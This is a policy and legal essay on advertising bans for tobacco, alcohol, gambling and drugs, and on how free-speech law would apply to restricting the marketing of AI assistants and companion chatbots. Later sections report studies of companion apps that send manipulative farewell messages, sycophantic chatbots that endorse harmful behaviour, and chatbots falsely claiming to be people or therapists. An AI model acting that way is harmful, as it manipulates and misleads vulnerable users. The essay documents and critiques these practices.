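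Fifteen of the 24 studies examined the American broadcast ban, and their estimates vary widely. One estimated that consumption in 1992 was 3 to 4% lower than it would have been without the ban. Another estimated that the ban had raised consumption by 4.9%, though this was not significant. Consumption is hard to measure partly because the number of cigarettes smoked does not always track the amount of tobacco used. The amount of tobacco in each cigarette had been falling since the mid-1950s, and smokers may have made up for this by smoking more cigarettes.

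In 2003, Lancaster and Lancaster reviewed many of the same studies and concluded instead that bans probably have little or no effect. Of the 199 separate estimates they counted, 70.8% did not show a statistically significant reduction. Quentin and colleagues object that this method gives more weight to studies that report more estimates. It also treats a small reduction that fails a significance test as no reduction. These objections are fair, but *The Effect of Cigarette Advertising Bans on Consumption* (2008), which pooled the published research more formally, did not find a significant effect either.

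None of this is very surprising if most of the bans were partial. The more informative studies compare countries that have weak laws with countries that have strict ones. Laugesen and Meads (1991), Stewart (1993), and Saffer and Chaloupka (2000) all used data from 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nelson used 20 OECD countries, and Blecher used 51 countries, including 30 developing ones.

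| Study | Period | Estimated effect on consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Laugesen and Meads | 1960–1986 | 6.8% lower if every country had a comprehensive ban |
| Stewart | 1964–1990 | 3.8% higher in countries with a ban of any kind |
| Saffer and Chaloupka | 1970–1992 | Comprehensive bans: 5.4% less tobacco and 7.4% fewer cigarettes. Limited bans: little or no effect |
| Nelson | 1970–1995 | No effect, however strict the ban |
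| Blecher | 1990–2003 | Comprehensive bans: 6.7% lower. Limited bans: no significant effect |

Stewart suggested that consumption was higher under a ban because banning advertisements also removed the health warnings in them. Blecher calls the increase statistically significant, while Quentin and colleagues say it was not. Stewart did not distinguish bans in one medium from bans in all media, so the study provides little evidence about comprehensive bans. Blecher also notes that Stewart had worked as a consultant for European cigarette manufacturers, although it is not known whether they paid for this research.

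### The dispute over Saffer and Chaloupka

Saffer and Chaloupka's 2000 study is the main source for the claim that only comprehensive bans work. It covered seven types of advertising: television, radio, outdoor, print, cinema, shop displays and sponsorship. Saffer and Chaloupka classed a country's law as weak if it banned up to two of these, limited if it banned three or four, and comprehensive if it banned at least five. They controlled for prices, incomes, unemployment, permanent differences between countries, and changes that affected every country in the same year.

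The result in the table comes only from the years after 1983. When Saffer and Chaloupka used all the years from 1970, people in countries with comprehensive bans seemed to smoke slightly more, though the difference was generally not significant. They explained that too few countries had comprehensive bans in the early years to give a precise estimate, which is a reasonable argument for using later data. But they narrowed the period after the full data did not show an effect, so the result is less convincing than if they had planned to use only those years.

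Nelson objected that two things that change steadily over time will look related even if neither affects the other. Between 1970 and 1995, smoking fell in many rich countries while advertising bans became stricter. When Nelson studied the yearly change in consumption instead of its level, the effect of the bans disappeared.

Nelson's study has weaknesses too. Blecher says it reported some results selectively and did not account for changes that affected all countries in the same year, such as a general shift in attitudes to smoking. Using a second model that allowed for the possibility that lower smoking leads to bans, Nelson did estimate that bans reduced smoking, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

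Blecher's own results changed with the method. In developing countries, limited bans seemed to reduce consumption by 13.6% and comprehensive bans by 23.5%, although the second figure is about 21% when converted from the model's logarithmic scale. The estimate for limited bans is based on very little evidence, since only one of the 30 developing countries had a limited ban in 1990 and none did in 2005.

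Smoking is addictive, so consumption this year depends heavily on consumption last year. When Blecher added the previous year's consumption to the model, the effect of bans disappeared in the full group of countries. In developing countries, a small effect of comprehensive bans remained, but it was only weakly significant. However, the effect of price also stopped being significant in this model, although a large body of research shows that people smoke less when cigarettes cost more. The data may have been too limited for this model to estimate the effects reliably.

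### The latest tobacco meta-analysis

*Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 newer studies. Where bans were in force, the odds of being a smoker were 20% lower (95% confidence interval 5 to 32%) and the risk of starting to smoke was 37% lower (95% confidence interval 18 to 52%). There was no clear link between bans and quitting.

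A 20% reduction in the odds of smoking reduces the number of smokers by less than 20%. If a quarter of adults smoke, the odds are one to three. Cutting those odds by 20% would lower the smoking rate from 25% to about 21%, so roughly one smoker in six would no longer smoke.

Even this is much larger than the effect in most of the older studies, and there are good reasons to doubt that the bans caused all of it. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, acknowledges that most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group. The reviewers judged nearly all of them to have a moderate or high risk of bias. The results also varied far more than chance could explain, so the average of 20% may not describe any particular ban. Most of the studies examined partial bans, which should have had little effect according to Saffer and Chaloupka. Either partial bans work better than Saffer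 and Chaloupka thought, or the new estimates also include the effects of taxes, smoke-free laws and changing attitudes.

There is moderate evidence that comprehensive bans reduce smoking, but weak evidence about how much. A 5 to 7% reduction in consumption is plausible. The evidence that partial bans reduce smoking is weak and inconsistent.

The link with starting but not quitting makes sense, because addicted smokers do not need advertisements to remind them to smoke. It also means that a ban may take decades to prevent many deaths, since it most helps people who would otherwise have started smoking in their teens.

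The evidence is stronger for young people than for adults, but it mostly concerns exposure to advertising rather than bans. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites a 2011 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. The review covered 19 studies that followed more than 29,000 people aged 8 to 18, and it concluded that tobacco advertising makes adolescents more likely to start smoking. The studies measured exposure before the young people started smoking, which helps rule out the possibility that they noticed the advertisements because they already smoked. But teenagers who are curious about smoking, or whose friends smoke, may both notice more advertisements and be more likely to start.

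### Alcohol: weak evidence on bans, better evidence on young people

Cochrane's 2014 review of alcohol advertising bans found only three studies of actual bans, all in American states or Canadian provinces and published in 1976, 1980 and 1991. Each compared the trend in drinking before and after a change in the law with the trend in a place where the law had not changed. According to *Do alcohol control policies work?*, which assessed the review, the studies were too old and flawed to give a clear answer.

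A broader review by the WHO's cancer research agency, *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, found no informative studies of fully comprehensive bans. It did find a study linking Norway's 1975 ban, one of the strictest, to a 7.1% reduction in drinking. But the study followed one country over 46 years, during which much besides advertising changed.

Saffer studied 17 countries from 1970 to 1983 and found that alcohol consumption was about 16% lower in those that banned advertising for spirits, and another 11% lower in those that also banned it for beer and wine. Advertising alone probably doesn't explain differences this large, since people in countries where many disapprove of alcohol may both drink less and be more willing to ban its promotion. In a later study that tried to account for the effect of drinking levels on advertising laws, Saffer estimated that each additional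 ban reduced consumption by 5 to 8%. Nelson, who also studied tobacco, found that bans in European countries did not reduce adult drinking, according to Penn State.

A fall in average drinking does not necessarily reduce harm. Saffer estimates that nine in ten adults who drink do so without adverse effects, so a ban's effect on harm depends largely on whether it changes how the other tenth drink. Few studies examine this directly. One study by Saffer used differences in advertising between large American cities to estimate that a ban on broadcast alcohol advertising would prevent about 2,000 road deaths a year. This is a prediction, not the result of a ban, and it assumes that companies would not advertise more elsewhere.

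Saffer and Dhaval Dave made a similar prediction for American adolescents. They estimated that banning all local alcohol advertising, about a third of the total, might reduce the share who drink each month from 25% to 21% and the share who binge drink from 12% to 7%. They found roughly similar patterns in two independent surveys, one of which followed the same people over time.

Other researchers have asked young people which alcohol advertisements they have seen and then followed them to find out how much they drink. Smith and Foxcroft (2009), in *The effect of alcohol advertising, marketing and portrayal on drinking behaviour*, reviewed such studies and thought the findings strengthened the case for concern, but could not rule out other explanations, such as differences between families. They also said the studies did not directly show that limiting advertising would reduce drinking. The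 IARC review, however, describes the link between alcohol marketing and drinking among young people as causal.

Researchers can rule out such differences by running experiments in which they assign who sees the advertisements. *Immediate effects of alcohol marketing communications and media portrayals on consumption* combined such experiments and gave qualified support to restricting alcohol advertising on screens. The effects on how much people drank immediately afterwards may be small, and short experiments cannot show how years of advertising affect drinking habits.

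The evidence that bans reduce drinking among adults is therefore weak, while the evidence that advertising encourages young people to drink is moderate. Researchers sometimes treat the second as proof of the first. An assessment of alcohol research, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, notes that one review called comprehensive bans cost-effective based on studies of exposure to advertising, not of regulation.

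### Gambling: short-term betting and untested bans

*The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2026) studied men in England during the 2022 football World Cup. It improved on earlier research into gambling advertisements by using a quasi-experiment, in which researchers use near-random differences in exposure to advertisements instead of assigning people to see them. The study found that television gambling advertisements increased betting during live football, even though the industry's voluntary limits on advertising during matches were in force.

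This design deals with the main weakness of surveys, which is that keen gamblers notice more gambling advertisements. But the study covers only one tournament and one group of men, and it measures betting rather than harm. Extra betting may be harmless, such as a £2 bet on a World Cup match that a man enjoys and can easily afford, but it may also cost a man who is trying to stop gambling his rent money.

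Researchers know less about the effects of restrictions. In *How did the 'whistle-to-whistle' ban affect gambling advertising on TV?* (2024), McGrane and colleagues compared 468 football matches on British television before the voluntary ban with 581 afterwards. The ban reduced gambling advertising around the matches, but the study did not measure whether viewers gambled less. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* (2025) reviewed quantitative studies up to February 2024, but summarised their findings in words instead of combining them into one estimate.

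National bans are difficult to evaluate. Italy extended its ban to sponsorship in 2019, only a year before the pandemic closed betting shops and suspended football. The Dutch restrictions began when the legal online market was still new. A fall in gambling in either country could easily have had another cause. Moderate evidence indicates that advertisements prompt some men to bet in the short term, but the evidence that bans reduce gambling harm is very weak. The World Cup study does not concern children, so it cannot show how seeing advertisements affects them later.

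### Prescription drugs: more treatment, but not always better treatment

The strongest evidence that advertising can enlarge a market comes from prescription drugs. In 2006 the US government introduced Medicare Part D, which helps older people pay for medicines. Drug companies responded by advertising more, particularly in areas with many older people. Younger people in those areas also saw the extra advertisements, although the programme generally did not cover them.

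Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood (2023), in *Prescription Drug Advertising and Drug Utilization*, used this difference to separate the effect of advertising from that of cheaper medicine. They compared people under 65 in areas where advertising had grown by different amounts. More advertising led many more of them to start treatment, and patients took their medicines more reliably. It also increased the use of unadvertised generic drugs.

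That last finding is hard to explain by brand switching. If advertisements only moved patients between brands, the use of unadvertised generics should have stayed the same or fallen. Instead, some people apparently saw an advertisement, went to a doctor and were prescribed a different drug for the same condition.

The study gives strong evidence that drug advertising increases use, but much weaker evidence about whether it improves health. Someone with untreated high cholesterol who may benefit from a statin counts as one new patient, and so does someone with mild symptoms that would have cleared up anyway, who may pay for a drug and risk its side effects without benefit. Better adherence is a more encouraging sign, because a doctor has already decided that the patient should take the drug, although some patients stop for good reasons.

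Advertising can also waste money even when the treatment is useful. If a patient asks for a heavily advertised brand that costs $300 a month and a $10 generic would work just as well, the advertisement has added $290 a month to the bill without improving the patient's health. A complete ban would prevent this waste, but people who see a doctor only because of an advertisement would no longer go. The study's results cover everyone under 65 together, so they do not show how advertising affects teenagers.

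Almost any fall in smoking improves health, so researchers can judge a tobacco advertising ban by how much people smoke. That measure would not work for AI assistants. If an advertising ban reduced ChatGPT use by 5%, researchers would still need to know whether users had given up homework help or late-night conversations that were making them lonelier.

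## Free-speech limits on advertising bans

An American legislature that banned advertising for AI assistants would have to defend the ban in court with the kind of evidence that tobacco researchers have argued over for decades. Before 1976 it would have needed almost no evidence, because the Supreme Court had held in *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942) that the First Amendment did not protect purely commercial advertising.

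### How advertising gained protection

Virginia considered pharmacists guilty of unprofessional conduct if they advertised prescription drug prices. Prices varied so much that, in one part of the state, the same antibiotic cost $1.20 at one pharmacy and $9 at another. A group of consumers sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976).

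Virginia argued that price competition would drive careful pharmacists out of business and that customers would suffer. The Court called this approach "highly paternalistic". The state could set professional standards for pharmacists, but it could not protect them from competition by keeping customers ignorant of lawful prices.

The decision rested largely on the audience's interests. The pharmacists only wanted to make money, but the Court thought a consumer's interest in prices might be "as keen, if not keener by far" than an interest in politics. Governments could still ban advertisements that were false or misleading, or that proposed an illegal sale.

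### The Central Hudson test

During the energy shortage of December 1973, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It kept the ban after the shortage ended, in order to save energy. A utility sued and won by eight votes to one in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The Court set out a four-part test for limits on commercial speech:

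1. **Lawful and truthful.** The advertisement must concern a legal activity and must not mislead. If it fails here, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. **Substantial interest.** The government must have an important reason for the restriction.
3. **Direct effect.** The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. **Fit.** The restriction must not limit more speech than the interest requires.

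Saving energy was clearly a substantial interest. The Court also accepted that the ban directly served that interest, because the company would hardly have fought it unless advertising increased sales. But the ban was broader than necessary, since it also stopped the company from promoting heat pumps and other equipment that could save electricity. The Commission had also not shown that a milder rule, such as requiring advertisements to state how efficient the equipment was, would fail.

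The Court later explained how strictly judges should apply the test. In 1989 it said that a restriction must reasonably fit the government's goal but does not have to be the mildest one possible. In 1993 it struck down Florida's ban on accountants soliciting business clients in person, because the state had offered neither studies nor anecdotes to show that the practice caused harm. Under that ruling, a government must prove that the harm is real and that the restriction will materially reduce it.

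### How the test tightened

| Case | Restriction | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Posadas* (1986) | Puerto Rico's ban on advertising casinos to its own residents | Upheld | Direct effect and fit, on which the Court trusted the legislature |
| *Edge Broadcasting* (1993) | Federal ban on lottery advertising by stations in states without a lottery | Upheld | Direct effect and fit, judged across all stations |
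| *44 Liquormart* (1996) | Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices outside shops | Struck down | Direct effect and fit |
| *Greater New Orleans* (1999) | Federal ban on broadcast advertising for private casinos, as applied where they were legal | Struck down | Mainly direct effect, because of the exemptions |
| *Lorillard* (2001) | Massachusetts's ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds | Struck down | Fit |
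| *Western States* (2002) | Federal ban on advertising particular drugs that pharmacists mix to order | Struck down | Fit |
| *Sorrell* (2011) | Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs | Struck down | Direct effect and fit, under a stricter version of the test |

In *Posadas*, five of the nine justices accepted, without asking for proof, the legislature's belief that advertising would make residents gamble more. They added that a government with the power to ban casinos must also have the lesser power to ban advertising for them. This reasoning would have allowed governments to ban advertising for almost any product, including AI assistants.

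The Court was also generous to the government in *Edge*. The radio station was in North Carolina, which had no lottery, but more than 90% of its listeners were in Virginia, which did. Banning its lottery ads did little to protect North Carolina's policy. The Court upheld the ban anyway because it judged the rule by how well it worked in general.

The Court became much more demanding in *44 Liquormart*. Rhode Island had fined a shop $400 over an advertisement that printed "WOW" beside pictures of rum and vodka without giving a price. The state defended its ban on advertising liquor prices by arguing that such advertising would make liquor cheaper and increase drinking. All nine justices rejected the ban, though they disagreed about why. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Rhode Island had not shown that the ban would significantly reduce drinking, and that the state could have raised taxes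 or paid for an education campaign instead. Most of the justices also backed away from the deference the Court had shown in *Posadas*.

The casino advertising ban in *Greater New Orleans* failed largely because of its exemptions. It barred private casinos from advertising on television but exempted casinos owned by Native American tribes. The ban might therefore send gamblers to a different casino without reducing gambling. A law that banned advertising for ChatGPT but not for an assistant built into a search engine would have the same weakness.

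In *Lorillard*, the Court accepted evidence that advertising encourages young people to use tobacco, but found that Massachusetts's ban on advertisements within 1,000 feet of any school or playground restricted too much speech for its purpose. The ban would have applied to roughly 90% of the land in the state's largest cities, and adults there would have lost information about a product they could legally buy. The free-speech ruling applied only to cigars and smokeless tobacco, because a federal statute already prevented the state from regulating cigarette advertising in this way.

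The federal law in *Western States* let pharmacists mix drugs for individual patients without FDA approval, as long as they did not advertise particular drugs. Congress wanted to stop small pharmacies from becoming unregulated drug manufacturers. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a five-justice majority, said that restricting speech "must be a last—not first—resort" and that Congress could instead have limited how much a pharmacy made or banned wholesale sales.

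Drug sales representatives in Vermont used prescribing records to tailor their pitch to each doctor. In *Sorrell*, the Court doubted that a state law restricting this practice protected privacy, because pharmacies could still give the records to almost anyone except marketers. Vermont also wanted to reduce spending on expensive brand-name drugs, but the Court held that the state could not do so by making truthful marketing less persuasive. The Court applied "heightened" scrutiny because the law singled out marketers, though it said that the ordinary test for commercial speech would have produced the same result.

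Governments can still defend an advertising restriction in court if it is narrow and they have strong evidence for it. In 1995 the Court upheld a Florida rule that stopped lawyers from writing to accident victims and their families for 30 days after the accident. The state bar had studied the problem for two years and collected surveys and complaints. A rule that briefly stopped a companion app from promoting upgrades to a user who had just mentioned suicide would have a similar justification, but the state would need similar evidence.

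### A ban on all advertising for AI assistants

If a state banned all advertisements for AI assistants to reduce emotional dependence and excessive use, the ban would have to pass the rest of the test, because assistants are legal and many advertisements for them are true. A court would probably accept that preventing serious psychological harm is a substantial interest.

Showing a direct effect would be much harder. The state would need evidence that using assistants harms a significant number of people, and that advertising leads those people to start using them or to use them more. A study showing only that advertising increases downloads would not be enough. The state would also have to explain why its ban would work if people could still learn about assistants from friends, news articles and phones that come with them installed.

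A court would probably strike down the law even if the state had good evidence on these points. A complete ban would stop a company from advertising an assistant with better protections for children, much as New York's ban stopped the utility from promoting heat pumps. The court would ask why the state had not targeted false claims, required a warning, regulated the features that make people dependent, or run its own campaign about the risks. The state would have to show that these measures were inadequate, and it would almost certainly fail.

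### A ban on advertising companion chatbots to minors

A narrower law might ban advertising companion chatbots to people under 18. Protecting children is a substantial interest, but a court would first ask whether minors could lawfully use the product. If the state had made it illegal to offer companion chatbots to minors, advertisements inviting them to sign up would propose an illegal transaction and lose First Amendment protection. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 1973, when it let Pittsburgh stop a newspaper from listing jobs under separate headings for men and women because sex discrimination in hiring was illegal.

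If minors could still use the chatbots, the state would need evidence. California lost a similar case, *Junior Sports Magazines v. Bonta* (2023), over a law against firearm advertising that would attract minors. The federal appeals court noted that minors in California could lawfully hunt and shoot under adult supervision. The state had not shown that the ads led minors to obtain or use guns illegally, and the law also covered truthful ads for lawful activities.

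For companion chatbots, a state could survey teenagers about how they found the apps, and compare sign-ups in places that received different amounts of advertising. It would also need research on what happened to those teenagers afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on manipulative farewells would help only a little, because the participants were adults and had already started talking to the app.

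The wording of a law would matter as much as the evidence for it. A law limited to advertisements in children's games and those shown to accounts that a platform knows belong to minors would leave most advertising to adults unrestricted. If it covered any advertisement a teenager might see, it would be too broad, like the rules struck down in *Lorillard*. A judge would also ask whether parental consent or safer design could protect teenagers without restricting advertising. A narrow law with direct evidence of harm would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, but a state would probably lose if it relied on a general feeling that children should not have artificial friends.

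### A ban on unsupported therapy claims

The easiest of the three laws to defend would forbid a company from claiming, without adequate evidence, that its assistant treats a mental illness. A misleading claim fails the first part of the test, so the state would not have to prove that the law reduced the use of assistants or improved anyone's health. It would need evidence of how ordinary users understood the claim and what the company knew when it made the claim.

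The hardest question would be how much evidence the law could require for advertising claims. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that POM Wonderful had misled people by claiming that its pomegranate juice could treat or prevent heart disease and other illnesses. But the court rejected a requirement that the company have two randomised trials before making any future claim about disease, because the FTC had not justified requiring more than one. An AI therapy law that required several large trials for every claim could face the same objection.

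A court might also ask whether a disclaimer would be enough. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the same appeals court told the FDA to consider disclaimers before banning health claims for food supplements that had some scientific support. A company with one small but promising study might therefore be able to advertise the result if it explained the study's limits. A disclaimer would be much less useful for a claim like "cures depression" if the company had no evidence for it.

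The law would also have to define who makes a claim. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), some Character.AI characters "present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors". Users created many of these characters, and the company did not write each reply. If the company put such a character in an advertisement, a court could easily treat its self-description as the company's claim. A self-description that appeared only during a conversation would raise a harder question about the status of chatbot output.

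### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

An advertisement for ChatGPT is OpenAI's speech, even if ChatGPT wrote it, because OpenAI chose to publish it. By contrast, nobody at the company chooses the individual sentences ChatGPT sends to a user. If those sentences are not speech under the First Amendment, a state could regulate them much as it regulates other product features. If they are speech, a rule about their content would usually have to survive strict scrutiny unless the message was commercial.

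Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother had sued Character Technologies. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, as a beer seller can challenge a law about who may buy beer. But she declined to rule so early in the case that the chatbot's words were speech. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media, which courts have protected, but had not explained how they were alike. Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content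 to a language model.

Conway also let the product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check ages, rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide that chatbot output is unprotected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, explains that a defendant cannot automatically appeal such a ruling. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

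Critics found Conway's hesitation hard to understand. The digital rights group EFF argued in the case that chatbot output can reflect expressive choices by the people who build and use the system. It warned that if this output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticised it. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, replied that language models produce text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, so their output should not count as speech.

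EFF's warning is the stronger argument. A law against chatbots that criticise the president would be censorship by any ordinary standard, and it would mainly harm readers. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Christian Dobson Santiago develops this point by starting from the audience's rights, as the Supreme Court did in *Virginia Pharmacy*. The Court has also protected Americans' right to receive propaganda from foreign governments, whether or not those governments had rights themselves. On this view, a court would not need to decide whether a chatbot is a speaker.

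Listeners' rights could also protect companies from almost any regulation. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and that this would probably defeat most injury claims. Dobson Santiago proposes that courts limit this protection to the ideas a chatbot expresses and exclude the way a company designed it. Ideas and design are hard to separate when a company designs a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate language, because the alleged defect is what the chatbot says.

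Later decisions have not settled the matter. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge considered personalised feeds for minors a "mirror" of users' interests and not speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objected that this reasoning protects a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. A state could argue that an assistant also mirrors its user, but the comparison is imperfect because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while an assistant produces new sentences.

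In September another federal judge let Minnesota keep enforcing its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, which Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged on free-speech grounds. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that the judge found xAI had not shown irreparable harm and left the main First Amendment question for later. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on ordinary conversations.

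The next important decision may come from lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of them, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

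Even if courts decide that chatbot output is speech, they could treat some of it as commercial. In a 1983 case about leaflets promoting condoms, the Supreme Court considered whether the leaflets were advertisements, whether they mentioned a product and whether the company had an economic motive. "Upgrade to keep talking to me" would probably be commercial speech on all three grounds. But "I'll be lonely without you" names no product, so a state might have to meet a stricter standard to restrict it.

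Whether chatbot output is protected speech also affects the hypothetical ban on advertising to minors. A state could make that ban easier to defend by first banning companion chatbots for minors. But in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because games are protected speech. If courts treat companion chatbots the same way, they could strike down the product ban, and the advertisements would again propose a legal transaction.

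### Canada and Europe

Canadian and European courts also protect advertising, but they have allowed broader bans. They use proportionality review, in which a judge weighs the benefit of a restriction against the harm it does to a protected right. In Canada, a restriction must have a pressing objective, be rationally connected to that objective, limit the right as little as reasonably possible, and do more good than harm. This test closely resembles the Central Hudson test, so the results differ mainly because judges differ in how much they trust legislatures and how highly they value advertising.

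In *Irwin Toy* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Quebec's ban on commercial advertising aimed at children under 13. Experts disagreed about the age at which children understand that an advertisement is trying to persuade them, but the majority held that Quebec could reasonably choose an age within the range the evidence supported. A Canadian province could probably defend a ban on advertising companion chatbots to young children in the same way, without having to prove that each advertisement caused harm.

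Canada's Supreme Court does not always defer to the government on advertising bans, even for tobacco. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), it struck down a federal ban on nearly all tobacco advertising by five votes to four. The majority accepted, partly on common sense, that advertising affects smoking. But it found that the government had not shown why it needed to ban plain product information as well as advertisements that associated smoking with an attractive life. The government had also refused to disclose its research on alternatives to the ban.

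Parliament responded in 1997 with a law that allowed some factual and brand advertising to adults, for instance in publications with at least 85% adult readers. The law banned lifestyle advertising and advertising that might appeal to young people, and Parliament later added a complete ban on sponsorship. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld these rules in *JTI-Macdonald* (2007). Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that when companies use advertising to encourage harmful and addictive behaviour, "its value becomes tenuous". An American court would be unlikely to treat truthful advertising for a legal product as less valuable for this reason.

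The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against 46 countries, protects commercial speech but gives governments considerable freedom to restrict it. In *Hachette Filipacchi Presse Automobile and Dupuy v. France* (2009), it upheld a €30,000 fine against a magazine publisher and its director over a photograph of the racing driver Michael Schumacher with a tobacco brand's logo on his clothes. The publisher pointed out that television viewers saw the same logos during races. The court found it sufficient that such images could encourage people, especially the young, to smoke, and did not ask whether the photograph or the French ban had affected smoking. The EU's own top court gave lawmakers similar freedom to restrict speech when it upheld the 2003 tobacco advertising directive.

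The European Court of Human Rights does not accept every restriction on advertising. In 2018 it ruled against Lithuania for fining a clothing company over advertisements that showed figures resembling Jesus and Mary, because the authorities had not adequately explained why they were harmful. The tobacco cases also would not automatically justify a complete ban on advertising AI assistants. In the French case, the court relied partly on a European consensus that governments should strictly regulate tobacco advertising, and no such consensus exists for AI assistants.

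## Rules that already limit how AI assistants are marketed

American states and the European Union have restricted what companies may claim about AI assistants, how chatbots behave towards children and, in a few cases, whether children can use them. They have mostly not restricted posters and commercials themselves. Some of the rules about behaviour also limit marketing, because chatbot messages that plead with a user to stay promote the product.

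### How companies promote assistants and companions

AI companies advertise in places where some older industries no longer can. In autumn 2025 Friend, which sells a pendant containing an AI companion, spent more than $1 million on posters in the New York subway, where the transport authority does not accept alcohol advertisements. Passengers wrote insults on many of Friend's posters. Other companies advertise virtual girlfriends and boyfriends on social media.

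Companies also promote assistants through free offers. In 2025 OpenAI gave American and Canadian students about two months of its paid plan for free around final exams, and Google gave American students a free year of its paid plan. The companies hoped that some new users would stay and pay, as bookmakers do when they offer welcome bonuses. But a student who cancels in time has lost no money and may have learned something from the assistant.

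Bundling reaches people who did not seek out an AI assistant. In 2025, the Indian mobile operator Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid search assistant. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household Office subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had hidden from about 2.7 million customers that they could keep their old plan at the old price. The regulator relied on ordinary consumer law, which covers misleading statements about a subscription whether or not it includes AI.

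An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119* (2026), describes companion apps that offer characters for friendship, romance, mentoring and therapy. It also treats ChatGPT as a possible companion, noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared it to the AI in the film *Her* and promised that it could "act like a friend". A law limited to paid advertising would not cover remarks like these, even though they probably reach more people than most posters.

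### Experiments on farewells and flattery

De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps found large differences in how often the apps sent a manipulative message when a user said goodbye. PolyBuzz did so after 59% of farewells and Talkie after 57%, compared with 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, never did, and the overall figure of 37% is the average for the other five. A company can therefore build a companion app without these messages, so a law against them would not abolish the product.

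In the experiments, participants talked to a chatbot and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of the manipulative tactics, chosen at random, and the researchers measured how long people stayed and how much they wrote. The most effective tactic hinted that the user was about to miss something, such as a selfie the chatbot had taken. The largest effect was a 14-fold increase, but from a low base, because most people leave after an ordinary goodbye. If 100 people sent a total of 25 messages after an ordinary goodbye, a 14-fold increase would bring the total to 350, or three or four each.

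Flattery may bring people back even if the chatbot doesn't send them a message as they leave. The California committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise its user. The study found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted the chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Their wish to return is weaker evidence than an actual return, but it gives a company a commercial reason to leave the flattery in.

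In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about such behaviour. They called manipulating users to increase retention a "dark pattern", a design that undermines a person's ability to choose. Parents had told them about chatbots that claimed to be real people and said they felt abandoned when a child left. These reports cannot show how common the problem is, though the audit found similar messages on five of six apps.

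### Claims to be a therapist

Nevada and Illinois both passed laws in 2025 on AI presented as therapy. In Nevada, a company may not state or imply that its AI system can provide professional mental health care, and each violation can cost it up to $15,000. The rule also covers what the chatbot tells users about itself, so it governs design as well as advertising.

The Illinois law goes further by restricting access as well as advertising. Nobody may offer or advertise therapy in the state unless a licensed professional provides it, and violators face fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. A company with an effective AI therapist therefore could not supply it in Illinois, even if its advertisements were accurate.

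California has regulated what AI companies claim about their services more than the services themselves. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 489 has barred AI companies from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. The ban covers both advertisements and the chatbot's own words, so a company cannot avoid it by putting "Dr" in a character's name instead of in an advertisement.

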